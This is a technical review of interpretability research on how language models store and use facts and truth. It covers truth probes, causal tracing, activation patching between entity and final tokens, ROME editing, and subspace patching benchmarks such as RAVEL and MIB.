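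In early layers of the 13B model, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions aligned only in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like a close association between two words, such as "Beijing" and "China". This association correlates with truth in statements like "Beijing is in China" but with falsehood in negations like "Beijing is not in China".

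One of their probes uses the difference between the average vectors of true and false statements:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top x)$$

Here $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the two averages, $x$ is the vector at the full stop (with the dataset's mean subtracted), and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Logistic regression may find a different direction if truth overlaps with another feature that varies in the data, because it tilts its direction to reduce interference from that feature. This can improve its classification of statements but move its direction away from the one that represents truth.

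The probes transferred well between topics in the two larger models. Marks and Tegmark trained them on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, and with every training method the probes correctly classified more than 95 percent of the statements about Spanish words. The two datasets have no subject or sentence template in common, so the probes can't have relied on particular words.

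The truth probes might still have detected how plausible the text was. The probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to a statement correlates strongly with its truth for cities ($r = 0.85$) and Spanish words ($r = 0.95$). For negated statements the correlation is negative, because the model assigns France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark therefore trained other probes to tell likely from unlikely endings in text that made no factual claims. These worked for Spanish words but did worse than chance on some datasets, especially those where true statements tend to be improbable. The truth probes evidently detect something beyond plausibility. But every statement was simple and uncontroversial, so the experiments can't show whether the probes detect what is true or what people commonly believe.

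### Making false statements look true

Marks and Tegmark next tested whether the models use these directions. They took statements about Spanish words and, at the statement end, added $\theta$ to the vectors of false statements or subtracted it from those of true ones. They scaled $\theta$ so that, by the probe's measure, it would turn an average false statement into an average true one. For false statements, the effect is

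$$\text{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

$PD^+$ and $PD^-$ are the average values of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$ for true and false statements, and the asterisk marks the value after the intervention. A result of 0 means nothing changed, and a result of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones. The formula for true statements swaps the plus and minus superscripts.

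| Source of the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
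| Larger and smaller numbers | Difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about cities can change whether the model labels a statement about a Spanish word as true or false. Since the direction can't supply the right translation, this is good evidence that later tokens use a general signal about the claim. Patching between Chicago and Toronto could not show this.

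The last row makes it less certain that the signal represents truth. A direction learned from the plausibility of text had a large effect, although it predicted truth poorly on other datasets. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this, but they note that truth and probability are almost interchangeable for the Spanish statements. The model may therefore base some of its TRUE and FALSE labels on plausibility.

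### Differences between models

In their patching experiments, Marks and Tegmark found the same summarising at the end of the statement in the 7B and 13B models for both cities and Spanish words. In the 70B model, they found it for cities but not for Spanish words.

Yet adding or subtracting $\theta$ at the statement end changed the 70B model's answers about Spanish words. This is compatible with the patching result. The intervention shows that later layers respond to a truth signal at the statement end, while patching tests whether the vector normally there carries enough information to change the answer. The larger model may usually get that information directly from the Spanish word and its translation. The intervention also changed more vectors than patching, which changed only one.

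Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, found larger differences between GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model. They fine-tuned all three on short reasoning problems, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They set vectors to zero in one layer at a time, either at the full stops and question mark or at all the other tokens. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, the vectors at the punctuation were necessary and sufficient for good performance. The same was true in only one of the DeepSeek model's 24 layers and in none of Gemma's.

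The result for GPT-2 is less striking than it sounds. The five layers are the last five, and in those layers the question mark is necessary and sufficient by itself. Because the question mark ends the prompt, its importance may only reflect that the model produces its answer at that token. The full stops are necessary in layers 0 to 4, but not sufficient.

A second experiment tested the full stop more directly. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the vector at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one after "Ben is purple", then asked the model whether Ben was purple. The replacement worked best at layer 4 in GPT-2 and DeepSeek. In DeepSeek, the success rate jumped from about 20 to 60 percent at that layer and then fell. Replacing the words of the first sentence became much less effective around the same layer, which suggests that the information from those words had moved to the full stop.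 Replacing the full stop's vector had little effect in Gemma. Chauhan and colleagues suspect this is because of Gemma's longer context window or its training by distillation (learning from another model's outputs), but they tested neither explanation.

### Stated words and unstated attributes

The full stop also holds much of the sentence's wording. McCoy and colleagues trained small transformers to rebuild a sentence from the vector at its full stop, taken from five layers in each of seven language models. They counted a reconstruction as correct only if every word was right. Accuracy was perfect at every layer tested for sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", typically above 85 percent for lists of three to five nouns, and typically above 50 percent for more complex sentences.

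The scores for simple sentences are perfect even at the first layer, where the model has done little processing of the sentence's meaning. Attention can copy the embeddings of earlier words to the full stop in a single step, which may account for much of this result.

Linear probes can also identify a sentence's subject, verb and object from the vector at its full stop. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) trained probes on that token's last-layer vector in Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. The probes were highly accurate on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 possible occupations and five verbs.

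A model does not necessarily use these copies. In another experiment, Zhang and McCoy followed such a sentence with the start of its passive version, so that the model had to supply the original subject. They patched every token in turn, including the full stop between the two sentences. They report that the position where patching has an effect moves from the subject in early layers to the last token in late ones, and they report no role for the full stop.

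All of these probes target words that are in the text. A probe that finds Apple at the full stop of "Beats Music is owned by Apple." may only be reading the sentence's last word. A test of recalled attributes needs a sentence that leaves the owner out, such as "Beats Music released an update."

The closest published result is Gurnee and Tegmark's headline test, in which probes read the publication date better at an added full stop. The headline doesn't state its date, but the date belongs to the whole event it describes. In that respect, the date is more like the truth of a claim than a person's birth year.

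Truth probes don't show whether the end of a statement holds the entity's attributes either. To classify "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as false, the model presumably uses the stored fact that Chicago is in the United States. But the "Canada" token can attend to "Chicago" and pass on only a signal that the two don't match. The full stop could then encode that the statement is false without encoding the correct country.

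False statements would allow a direct test that none of these studies ran. A researcher could train a probe at the full stop to predict each city's real country when the sentence names a different one. Copying the stated country would give the wrong answer, but the probe might still predict the real one from a copy of the city's name. It would therefore have to beat the same words-only baseline as a probe at the entity.

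## Where the model uses the attribute: patching the entity token and the last token

If one probe can read Apple from the vector at "Music" and another can read it from the vector at "by", the model may rely on either vector, or on each at a different depth. To find out which, researchers change one vector at a time and observe the answer. Their experiments mostly show that the answer depends on the entity's vector in lower layers and on the last token's vector in upper layers. It is harder to determine what the entity's vector contains while the model still depends on it.

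### Adding noise and restoring one vector

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied this with causal tracing, which takes three runs. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", the first run is normal, and the researcher saves every vector. The second run adds random noise to the embeddings of the name's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings, so the model loses much of the information about which building the prompt names. The third run keeps the noise but puts one saved vector back, for example the one at "Needle" after layer 15, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. The indirect effect of the vector $x_i^\ell$ is the probability it recovers for the right answer $o$, here "Seattle":

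$$\text{IE}(i,\ell) = P(o \mid \text{noise},\ \text{clean } x_i^{\ell}) - P(o \mid \text{noise})$$

Meng and colleagues ran this on 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring a single vector helped substantially in two places, which they call the late site and the early site. The late site is the last prompt token in the last layers, where an effect is expected because the model produces its answer there. The early site is the final entity token in the middle layers. Restoring that token's vector at layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss.

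They also restored MLP and attention outputs separately, ten layers at a time, because restoring a single layer had almost no effect. At the final entity token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. At the last prompt token, attention outputs mattered more.

Some entities are exceptions to these averages. When the model recalls who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it is "Mitsubishi". An early word in such names already indicates the answer, so an experiment that changes only the name's final token will underestimate how much the model takes from the entity.

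*Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports the same two sites in every language model it tested. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) found more variation in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*. EuroLLM, a multilingual model with 42 layers, has an early MLP site at the final entity token, but XGLM, another multilingual model, does not. In both models, both MLPs and attention matter at the last token.

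The size of the effect at the early site also depends on how researchers corrupt the prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) used 145 pairs of prompts with GPT-2 XL. They corrupted the entity's name, either with noise or by swapping in another entity, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, and then restored MLP outputs. The peak at the final entity token was two to five times higher with noise than with a swap, where it hardly stood out. They suspect that noise breaks some of the model's mechanisms by giving it inputs unlike any real text, though they don't conclude that the results with noise are illusory. Their finding casts doubt on how sharply the MLP effect concentrates in a few layers. It bears less on the entity's vector as a whole, which researchers can test by swapping entities directly.

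### Entity token against last token

Agarwal ran such swaps in Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-2. The prompts came from eight families: capitals, official languages, past tenses, present participles, plurals, opposites, comparatives and chemical symbols. "Entity" here therefore includes words like "walk" in "The past tense of walk is" and "gold" in "The chemical symbol for gold is".

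The main experiment used 83 cases, each with two prompts that share a relation but name different entities. When the receiver was "The capital of France is" and the donor was "The capital of Japan is", Agarwal copied either the vector at "Japan" onto "France" or the vector at the donor's "is" onto the receiver's "is". The patch counted as a success if the model then answered "Tokyo".

In early and middle layers, patching the entity token succeeded in 90 to 100 percent of cases, while patching the last token succeeded in two cases out of 83, or about 2.4 percent. In late layers, patching the entity token succeeded in only 2 to 4 percent of cases, and patching the last token succeeded in 88 to 97 percent. The switch layer is the layer where the two success rates cross.

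Agarwal also measured the layer at which the relation starts to determine the answer at the last token. In these patches, the donor prompt keeps the entity but changes the relation. For example, the vector at "is" in "The official language of France is" replaces the vector at "is" in "The capital of France is", and the patch succeeds if the model answers "French". The relation's onset is the first layer where more than 40 percent of these patches succeed, provided the success rate also exceeds 40 percent at the next tested layer. The entity's onset is defined the same way, using last-token patches that change the entity.

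| Model | Number of layers | Relation onset | Entity onset | Switch layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 18–20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 20–22 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 24–26 |

The relation takes control 10 to 16 layers before the entity does, and the switch comes at 63 to 89 percent of the model's depth. Agarwal tested only every other layer, so each figure could be off by about a layer.

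The order holds in all four models at every threshold from 20 to 50 percent, but the gap shrinks from 10–20 layers at the lowest threshold to 4–10 at the highest. Almost all of this change comes from the relation, whose onset moves by 8 to 10 layers as the threshold rises, while the entity's moves by two at most. The relation evidently gains control gradually and the entity quite suddenly. This fits the attention-knockout experiments in GPT-2, where blocking the relation in any single layer did little damage.

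### Relation or finished answer

If the donor and receiver share an entity and the model answers "French", we can't tell whether the vector at "is" carried the instruction to name a language or already contained the word "French". Agarwal's wrong-entity control separates the two by taking the donor from "The official language of Japan is". If the patch carries only the relation, the model should apply it to France and answer "French", but if it carries the answer, the model should say "Japanese".

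In the layer where relation-only transfer peaks, the answer matched "French" in 79 to 86 percent of cases, depending on the model, and "Japanese" in at most 11 percent. So in the middle layers, the vector at "is" holds something like a request for a language, which the model can apply to whichever country is in the prompt.

In another test, Agarwal again changed both the relation and the entity and tracked which one prevailed at each layer. "French" dominated in the middle layers and "Japanese" in the late ones. The crossover came at layer 18 in Llama-3-8B and exactly at the entity's onset in the other three models. This test and the wrong-entity control should agree almost by construction, because both insert a donor with a different relation and a different entity, but Agarwal counts their agreement as converging evidence.

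Fierro and colleagues provide better support, having earlier made the same kind of patch in other models. They inserted the last token's vector from "The capital of France is" into "The language spoken in Germany is". The patch produced "Berlin" when the vector came from the middle layers and "Paris" when it came from later layers. The change coincided with the layers in which the answer first ranks top in the attention or MLP output at the last token.

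They also patched the last token's vector from the English prompt "France's capital is" into the Spanish prompt "La capital de Alemania es", and the model often named Germany's capital in English. So in XGLM and EuroLLM, the last token takes in the relation first, then the language of the answer, and finally the answer.

In Agarwal's control patches at the last token, random vectors almost never produced one of the expected answers. In the late layers, vectors from unrelated prompts replaced the receiving prompt's answer with their own in 92 to 97 percent of cases. At that depth, the vector at "is" largely determines the next word, whatever the rest of the prompt contains.

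### France and Japan in Llama-3-8B

The table below illustrates how these results fit together, using France and Japan as an example. The receiver is always "The capital of France is", which the model completes with "Paris" without patching. The layers come from Agarwal's averages for Llama-3-8B, so the change may occur at somewhat earlier or later layers for a single pair of prompts.

| Layer of the patch | "Japan" copied onto "France", from "The capital of Japan is" | "is" copied onto "is", from "The official language of Japan is" |
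|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 | Tokyo | Mostly Paris |
| 10 to 16 | Tokyo | Increasingly French, most often at layer 14 |
| 18 to 22 | Changes from Tokyo to Paris | Changes from French to Japanese |
| 24 and above | Paris | Japanese |

At layer 4, the vector at "is" does not yet contain much of the information needed for the answer. If a researcher replaces it, attention in later layers can still gather "capital" and "France" from the earlier tokens, so the answer usually stays the same. Replacing the vector at "France" does change the answer, because later layers get all their information about the country from that position.

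At layer 14, the vector at "is" determines what kind of answer the model will give. The patched vector specifies that the answer should be a language, and attention heads above layer 14 then read from the unpatched "France" token, so the model outputs "French". Replacing the vector at "France" with the one for "Japan" at the same layer still changes which country the answer is about.

By layer 24, the last token, "is", already holds the information that determines the answer. Replacing the vector at "France" at this layer still changes the input to later attention heads, but their contribution can no longer outweigh what "is" holds. Patching the vector at "is" makes the model answer "Japanese", largely regardless of the country or relation in the receiving prompt.

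Agarwal found a similar result with a different intervention, adding directions for a relation or an entity to the last token's vector. In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, relation directions produced the intended answer in 77 percent of cases and entity directions in 16 percent. In the late layers, relation directions produced it in 59 percent and entity directions in 95 percent.

### Identity or attribute

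Agarwal describes the late arrival of the entity as "delayed routing, not delayed knowledge". The experiment supports the claim about routing, because it shows that information about Japan is present at the entity token long before that information controls the next word. But the experiment doesn't show that this information includes Tokyo.

Patching the entity token in the earliest layers does little more than change the name in the prompt. A successful patch there shows only that the vector identifies the country, because later layers could still supply the capital.

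Meng and colleagues also restored a clean vector at the entity token while freezing the later MLPs at that token, so that these MLPs kept the outputs they had computed from the noisy name. If the restored vector already held the attribute, freezing the MLPs should only slightly reduce its effect. The vector lost its effect when restored in the lowest layers but kept most of it in higher layers. Freezing the attention layers instead did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers.

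This is good evidence that the early vector is mainly an input to a lookup and that the later one contains much of the result. But the frozen MLPs still add outputs based on a garbled name, and that interference may cause some of the lost effect. The experiment also relies on noise, which has the problems that Zhang and Nanda describe.

For newer models, the tests in which Hochman and colleagues froze the entity's vectors give a rough lower bound. Llama 3.1 8B could usually still answer when its entity vectors stopped changing at around layer 5, while the switch in its close relative Llama-3-8B comes at layers 20 to 22. So for about 15 layers, the entity's vectors seem to need no further processing, yet replacing them still changes the answer. These are the layers where the attribute is most likely to be both present at the entity and in use. But the MLPs at the last token could complete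 a lookup, so even in these layers the entity's vectors may not contain the finished attribute.

Agarwal's results may also depend on word order. All of the templates put the relation before the entity, so the vector at "Japan" may already favour Tokyo over other facts about Japan. The switch probably exists for both orders, since attention knockout gave similar layers for both, but Agarwal's figures apply only to prompts that put the relation first.

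David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, tried to separate the entity from what the model does with it. They gave Gemma-31B, among other models, a made-up order of the weekdays and asked which day follows a given one. They replaced the vector at that day with the vector at another day, the donor. In 100 percent of cases, the model answered with the day that follows the donor in the made-up order. When the prompt used the normal order, the answer followed that order, also in 100 percent of cases.

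David and Fomin conclude that the patch carries the day's identity and that the model then applies the order given in the prompt. The result rules out a fixed fact such as "Tuesday follows Monday" as the source of the answer. However, the donor vectors came from a prompt that stated the same order, so a donor could already have contained its day's successor. Taking the donor from a prompt with a different order would show whether it did. If the answer followed the receiving prompt's order, the patch would have carried only the identity.

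The same idea would work for facts. A researcher could take the vector at "Japan" from "The official language of Japan is" and insert it at "France" in "The capital of France is". If the model answered "Japanese", the vector would have held a finished answer that overrode the question. If it answered "Tokyo", the vector would still have identified the country or held several of its attributes. To distinguish between these two explanations, the researcher could freeze the later MLPs at the entity token, as Meng and colleagues did, but use a realistic entity where they used noise.

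The late site has a similar ambiguity. When a last-token patch changes the answer from "Paris" to "Tokyo", the patched vector may encode "Tokyo" itself, or it may encode Japan and the capital relation, from which later MLPs can produce "Tokyo". Fierro and colleagues found that such patches begin to work in the layers where the finished answer appears in the last token's updates, which suggests that the two stages occur in nearby layers.

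### Readable but no longer used

After the switch layer, replacing the vector at "France" rarely changes the answer. Yet the trained probes described earlier lose little accuracy at the entity token in the upper layers. The two findings come from different models and prompts, but together they imply that a probe can often read an attribute at the entity token in layers where the answer no longer depends on that token's vector.

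No layer comes after the final one, so the model uses the entity token's vector there only to predict the word that follows the name. A probe may find Apple in the last layer at "Music", but that copy can't affect the model's prediction of the word after "by".

"No longer used" applies only to the word the model is about to write. If the text continues with "Paris, and its official language is", each new token can attend to "France" again at every layer. The test also counts a patch as a failure unless the model's answer switches completely to the donor's, so it would miss a patch that only made "Paris" less likely. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the difference between the two answers' scores, which would reveal such partial effects.

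In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) measured both what can be read from a simpler model's tokens and what that model uses. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count the black squares and rectangles in an image, which it did without error. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and keeps a vector for each patch and for an extra classification token. It produces its answer from the classification token's vector. An object's patch therefore resembles the entity token in a factual prompt, and the classification token resembles the last prompt token.

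Huang and Chang trained linear probes for each kind of token to predict the total number of objects. They also copied vectors between pairs of images with different numbers of objects. The two methods gave conflicting results in several places.

| Token | Layers | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object patch | Middle | Poorly | Yes |
| Object patch | Final | Over 90 percent correct | No |
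| Classification token | Middle | About 90 percent correct | No |
| Classification token | Final | Over 90 percent correct | Yes |

In the most surprising result, Huang and Chang took an object that appears in both images and copied its middle-layer vector from the image with two objects into the image with one. The model then answered "two", although the image patch still showed the same object. The vector must have carried some information that the probe could barely read about the rest of the image. This information was incomplete, because in one pair with three objects and one, copying the shared object's vector raised the answer from one to two, but never to three.

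In the final layers, the object patches hold an accurate count that has no effect on the answer. Some of this follows from the architecture, as it does for the entity token in the last layer. The classification token in the middle layers is a more informative case, because its count is already accurate but replacing it does nothing. This is probably because attention keeps bringing in information from the object patches, which corrects the change. A probe that does well at the last prompt token in the middle layers could be misleading for the same reason.

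The comparison with factual recall has limits. Patches in a vision transformer can all attend to one another, so an object's vector can contain information about the total, whereas the vector at "Music" can't contain information from later tokens. Huang and Chang also studied a single model on artificial images, with 20 pairs for the patching. But their results show that a probe doesn't always work best where the model uses the information, and that a vector with a poor probe score can still be relevant.

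A similar gap can appear at a single token. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) studied how Llama-3.3-70B represents the expertise of a conversation partner who never states any credentials. At the last token before the model's reply, a probe that sorted partners into four levels of expertise was most accurate at layer 8 of 80 (79 percent) and fell to near chance by layer 40. To test whether the model used this information, Okamoto and Sarti added the difference between two partners' vectors at one layer and measured how much of it reached a probe at the last layer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36.

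Two problems make this result less conclusive. After a change at layer 8, more than 70 layers can recompute the partner's expertise from the conversation and cancel the change, whereas a change near the top reaches the last layer almost automatically. The measure also relies on a probe in a late layer, where expertise is barely readable. In a check without a probe, late changes did replace about a third of the five most likely next words, while changes at layer 8 replaced almost none. So the vector at layer 8 has little effect on the reply, but the model may still use information about expertise from other tokens.

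The switch is easiest to see in a very small model. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets. To choose a closing bracket, the model has to find the last bracket still open. Restoring the clean vector at the answer position had no effect before the second layer's attention step and restored every answer after it. Blocking that step from reading the matching bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points on distant pairs, compared with about 1 point for blocking a random connection. In this model, one attention step makes the whole transfer. In a large model, many heads in many layers contribute to it, so the switch layer marks the depth by which enough of them have done so.

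### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to choose which MLP to edit with ROME, the editing method they developed. They tried ROME at many layers and tokens in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last entity token, where they generalized to rephrased prompts without affecting facts about other entities. They generalized best at layer 18. This seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the model stores its facts.

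Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knows and found many with their strongest effects outside the layers that editing methods usually change, for example in layers 16 to 20. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of several layers and measured success as

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{false}}) - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}$$

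which is 1 if the edited model is certain of the false answer. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to change at layer 6. The correlation there was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the failure of tracing. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so within most layers there was little variation left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average. That left far more to explain, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.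 Tracing helped most when the edit closely imitated it, by training the model to give the right answer despite a noisy name.

The switch layer helps explain why ROME behaves so differently from a patch. In the last layer, an edit keyed to the entity token comes too late for attention to carry the new fact to the last prompt token, so it should fail there. But ROME also succeeded at layer 25 of 28, 89 percent of the way up. In Agarwal's models, replacing the entity's vector at that depth would have had little or no effect. GPT-J may switch unusually late, but the methods also differ. A patch inserts a vector that the model computed for another entity, whereas ROME searches for any vector that makes the new answer likely, and that vector may be much stronger than any the model would produce itself.

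Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, and that a change in one layer may override what the others contribute. In their view, many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had earlier conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a fact equally well. If so, the exact layer where a fact is stored would also be a poor guide to which layer to edit.

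Hochman and colleagues found redundant, multi-step paths at the entity token. Based on these paths, they propose that an edit succeeds because it changes a step the computation needs, whether or not the fact is stored there. This would explain why tracing places some facts in one layer while editing changes them in another. It also predicts that edits will work better in layers on a fact's path than in layers the path skips, but Hochman and colleagues didn't test any edits.

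If a second path can supply the old answer, changing one layer should sometimes leave that answer intact, so redundancy alone doesn't explain why edits succeed so often. A successful edit must also either outweigh the other path or change something both paths share, such as the vector that attention finally reads.

The dispute is about layers, and the choice of token has better support. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the role of the final entity token, and that ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. They add that finding out whether tracing also predicts the best token for each fact would require analyzing individual facts, as they did for layers.

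## Whether the directions that probes find carry the attribute

If a researcher replaces the vector at "Paris" with the one at "Tokyo" below the switch layer, the model gives the country as Japan, the language as Japanese and the continent as Asia. Replacing the whole vector changes every attribute at once, so it can't show which part of the vector holds the country, or whether a probe for the country uses the same part as the model. To find out, researchers replace only some directions of the vector and check which answers change.

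### Replacing part of a vector

This technique is called subspace patching. For the two cities, the patched vector is

$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - W^\top W)\,h_{\text{Paris}} + W^\top W\,h_{\text{Tokyo}}$$

The $k$ rows of $W$ are unit vectors at right angles to each other. Multiplying a vector by $W^\top W$ keeps the part that lies along those directions, and multiplying by $I - W^\top W$ keeps the rest. The patched vector is the Paris vector with Tokyo's values along the $k$ directions. The patch changes the vector along one direction when $k = 1$, and replaces the whole vector when $k$ equals the number of entries in the vector.

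The directions can come from a probe. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, learns them from the effects of patching instead. Each training example consists of two prompts and the answer that the model should give after the patch. For continents, the prompt might be "Paris is in the continent of", the donor "Tokyo is a large city" and the desired answer "Asia". DAS starts from random directions and adjusts them by gradient descent to minimise the average over all pairs of

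$$-\log P(\text{desired answer} \mid \text{prompt, patched along } W)$$

The language model's own weights stay fixed.

Probes are trained to find directions that predict the label, whereas DAS is trained to find directions that change the model's answer. This makes DAS a useful standard for judging probes, but it can mislead because it accepts any subspace that produces the desired answer. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) cites earlier evidence that a subspace can change the output through a pathway unrelated to the attribute. Its method uses only linear maps, because success with a nonlinear map would be weaker evidence. A learned subspace therefore needs testing on entities it wasn't trained on, and on questions whose answers it shouldn't change.

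### Paris and Tokyo in RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around both tests. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with four to six attributes for each. The main experiments patch the final entity token in Llama-2-7B and use mostly facts the model gets right.

Suppose a method has found directions for a city's continent, and a researcher patches Tokyo's values along those directions into the representation of Paris. The answer to "Paris is in the continent of" should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The Cause score is the percentage of cases in which the answer changes to match the entity the values came from. After the same patch, the answer to "People in Paris speak" should still be "French". The Isolate score is the percentage of cases in which answers about the other attributes stay the same. The overall score is the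 average of the two.

An average of 50 doesn't indicate success, because a patch that did nothing would score about 0 for Cause and 100 for Isolate, and a perfect whole-vector patch would score about 100 for Cause and 0 for Isolate. Real whole-vector patches averaged 40.5 on entities outside the training data, because they disturbed the other attributes and didn't always change the intended one.

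To get directions from a probe, Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier for the attribute and searched for the subspace whose removal most reduced the classifier's performance. Patching along this subspace scored 48.8, no better than leaving the vector unchanged. DAS scored 56.5, and multi-task DAS, which is also trained to keep the other attributes unchanged, scored 60.1.

The table shows where the probe's directions fell short for cities. All its figures are percentages for cities outside the training data. The classifier accuracies come from layer 7 and the patching scores from layer 16 of 32.

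| Attribute | Classifier accuracy | Probe subspace, Cause / Isolate | DAS, Cause / Isolate | Multi-task DAS, Cause / Isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 96 | 21.0 / 89.4 | 86.4 / 67.3 | 69.2 / 92.1 |
| Country | 78 | 55.8 / 38.2 | 83.8 / 30.1 | 65.6 / 82.7 |
| Time zone | 68 | 50.0 / 41.1 | 74.0 / 71.0 | 62.4 / 92.9 |
| Language | 60 | 48.0 / 44.6 | 74.0 / 36.3 | 51.7 / 86.4 |
| Latitude | 18 | 48.2 / 58.1 | 63.2 / 52.7 | 47.6 / 91.4 |
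| Longitude | 13 | 54.0 / 38.2 | 56.6 / 50.3 | 46.0 / 93.1 |

The continent is the easiest attribute to read, but patching along the probe's directions changed the model's answer in only 21 percent of cases. Patching along the directions from DAS changed it in 86 percent. The vector therefore contained a part that controls the answer, but the probe's directions mostly did not capture it.

Part of this gap comes from the size of the subspaces. Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 directions out of 4,096 and kept whichever number gave the best average. For attributes that a classifier reads well, the probe method usually did best with 32 or 128, while DAS usually did best with 512 or 2,048. Changing a small subspace disturbs less, but the subspace also carries less information. Subspace size probably also explains why the probe's directions for latitude changed the answer more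 often than those for continent, although the latitude classifier was right only 18 percent of the time. That accuracy is low mainly because the classifier had to predict the first token of the number, which is harder than what the regressions that read coordinates well at the same position have to do.

Huang and colleagues also tested the classifiers on known entities in new prompts. The classifiers scored almost 100 percent on every attribute, including verb definitions, which they got right only 3 percent of the time for new verbs. They had evidently memorised the entities, but the probe's subspaces still averaged only 50.9 in the patching test.

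### Attributes that move together

Huang and colleagues could not separate some attributes with any supervised method they tried. Changing a city's country tended to change its language, and changing its latitude tended to change its longitude. With ordinary DAS, patching the continent also changed the time zone in 62 percent of cases, which is unsurprising because time zones have names such as "America/Chicago". Continent and language were easier to separate.

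If the model works out a city's language partly from its country, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its language to Japanese, and no choice of directions at that point in the model would prevent this. The Isolate score counts the change in language as an error, so a low score can mean either that the directions are wrong or that the model doesn't store the two attributes independently.

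Separation also improves with depth. For a city's country in Llama-2-7B, the directions that multi-task DAS found in the earliest layers didn't work on new cities. Directions found from layer 8 onward changed the country fairly reliably, but the Isolate score was only about 50 percent at layer 8 and rose to about 80 percent by layer 16. In the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, freezing the entity's vectors at around layer 5 usually doesn't affect the answer. Llama-2-7B may differ, but the comparison suggests that a vector can be enough to answer questions well before its attributes lie along separate directions.

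### Comparing the entity token with the last prompt token

RAVEL's main experiments patch only the entity. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), applies the same kind of test at two positions, the final token of the city's name and the last prompt token. It uses three of the city attributes and the models Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The answer should change in the half of the test prompts that are about the patched attribute and stay the same in the other half. The table gives the percentage of correct outcomes, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

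| Model and method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) |
| Gemma-2 2B, whole vector | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) |
| Llama-3.1 8B, DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Llama-3.1 8B, whole vector | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

Without any intervention, the score would again be about 50 percent. DAS scores well above that for continents, but only 64 to 67 percent for countries, even at its best layer. It did better than every other method in the comparison, including sparse autoencoders, which break a vector into many features without using labels. Muratore and Mathis later matched supervised alignment on this benchmark with a method that takes its training targets from the model's own answers, so the result doesn't depend on a researcher supplying the correct ones.

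The table can't show which position is better, because Mueller and colleagues used the higher-scoring one at each layer. Their appendix compares the positions for the country attribute in Gemma-2 2B, and the result depends on the donor.

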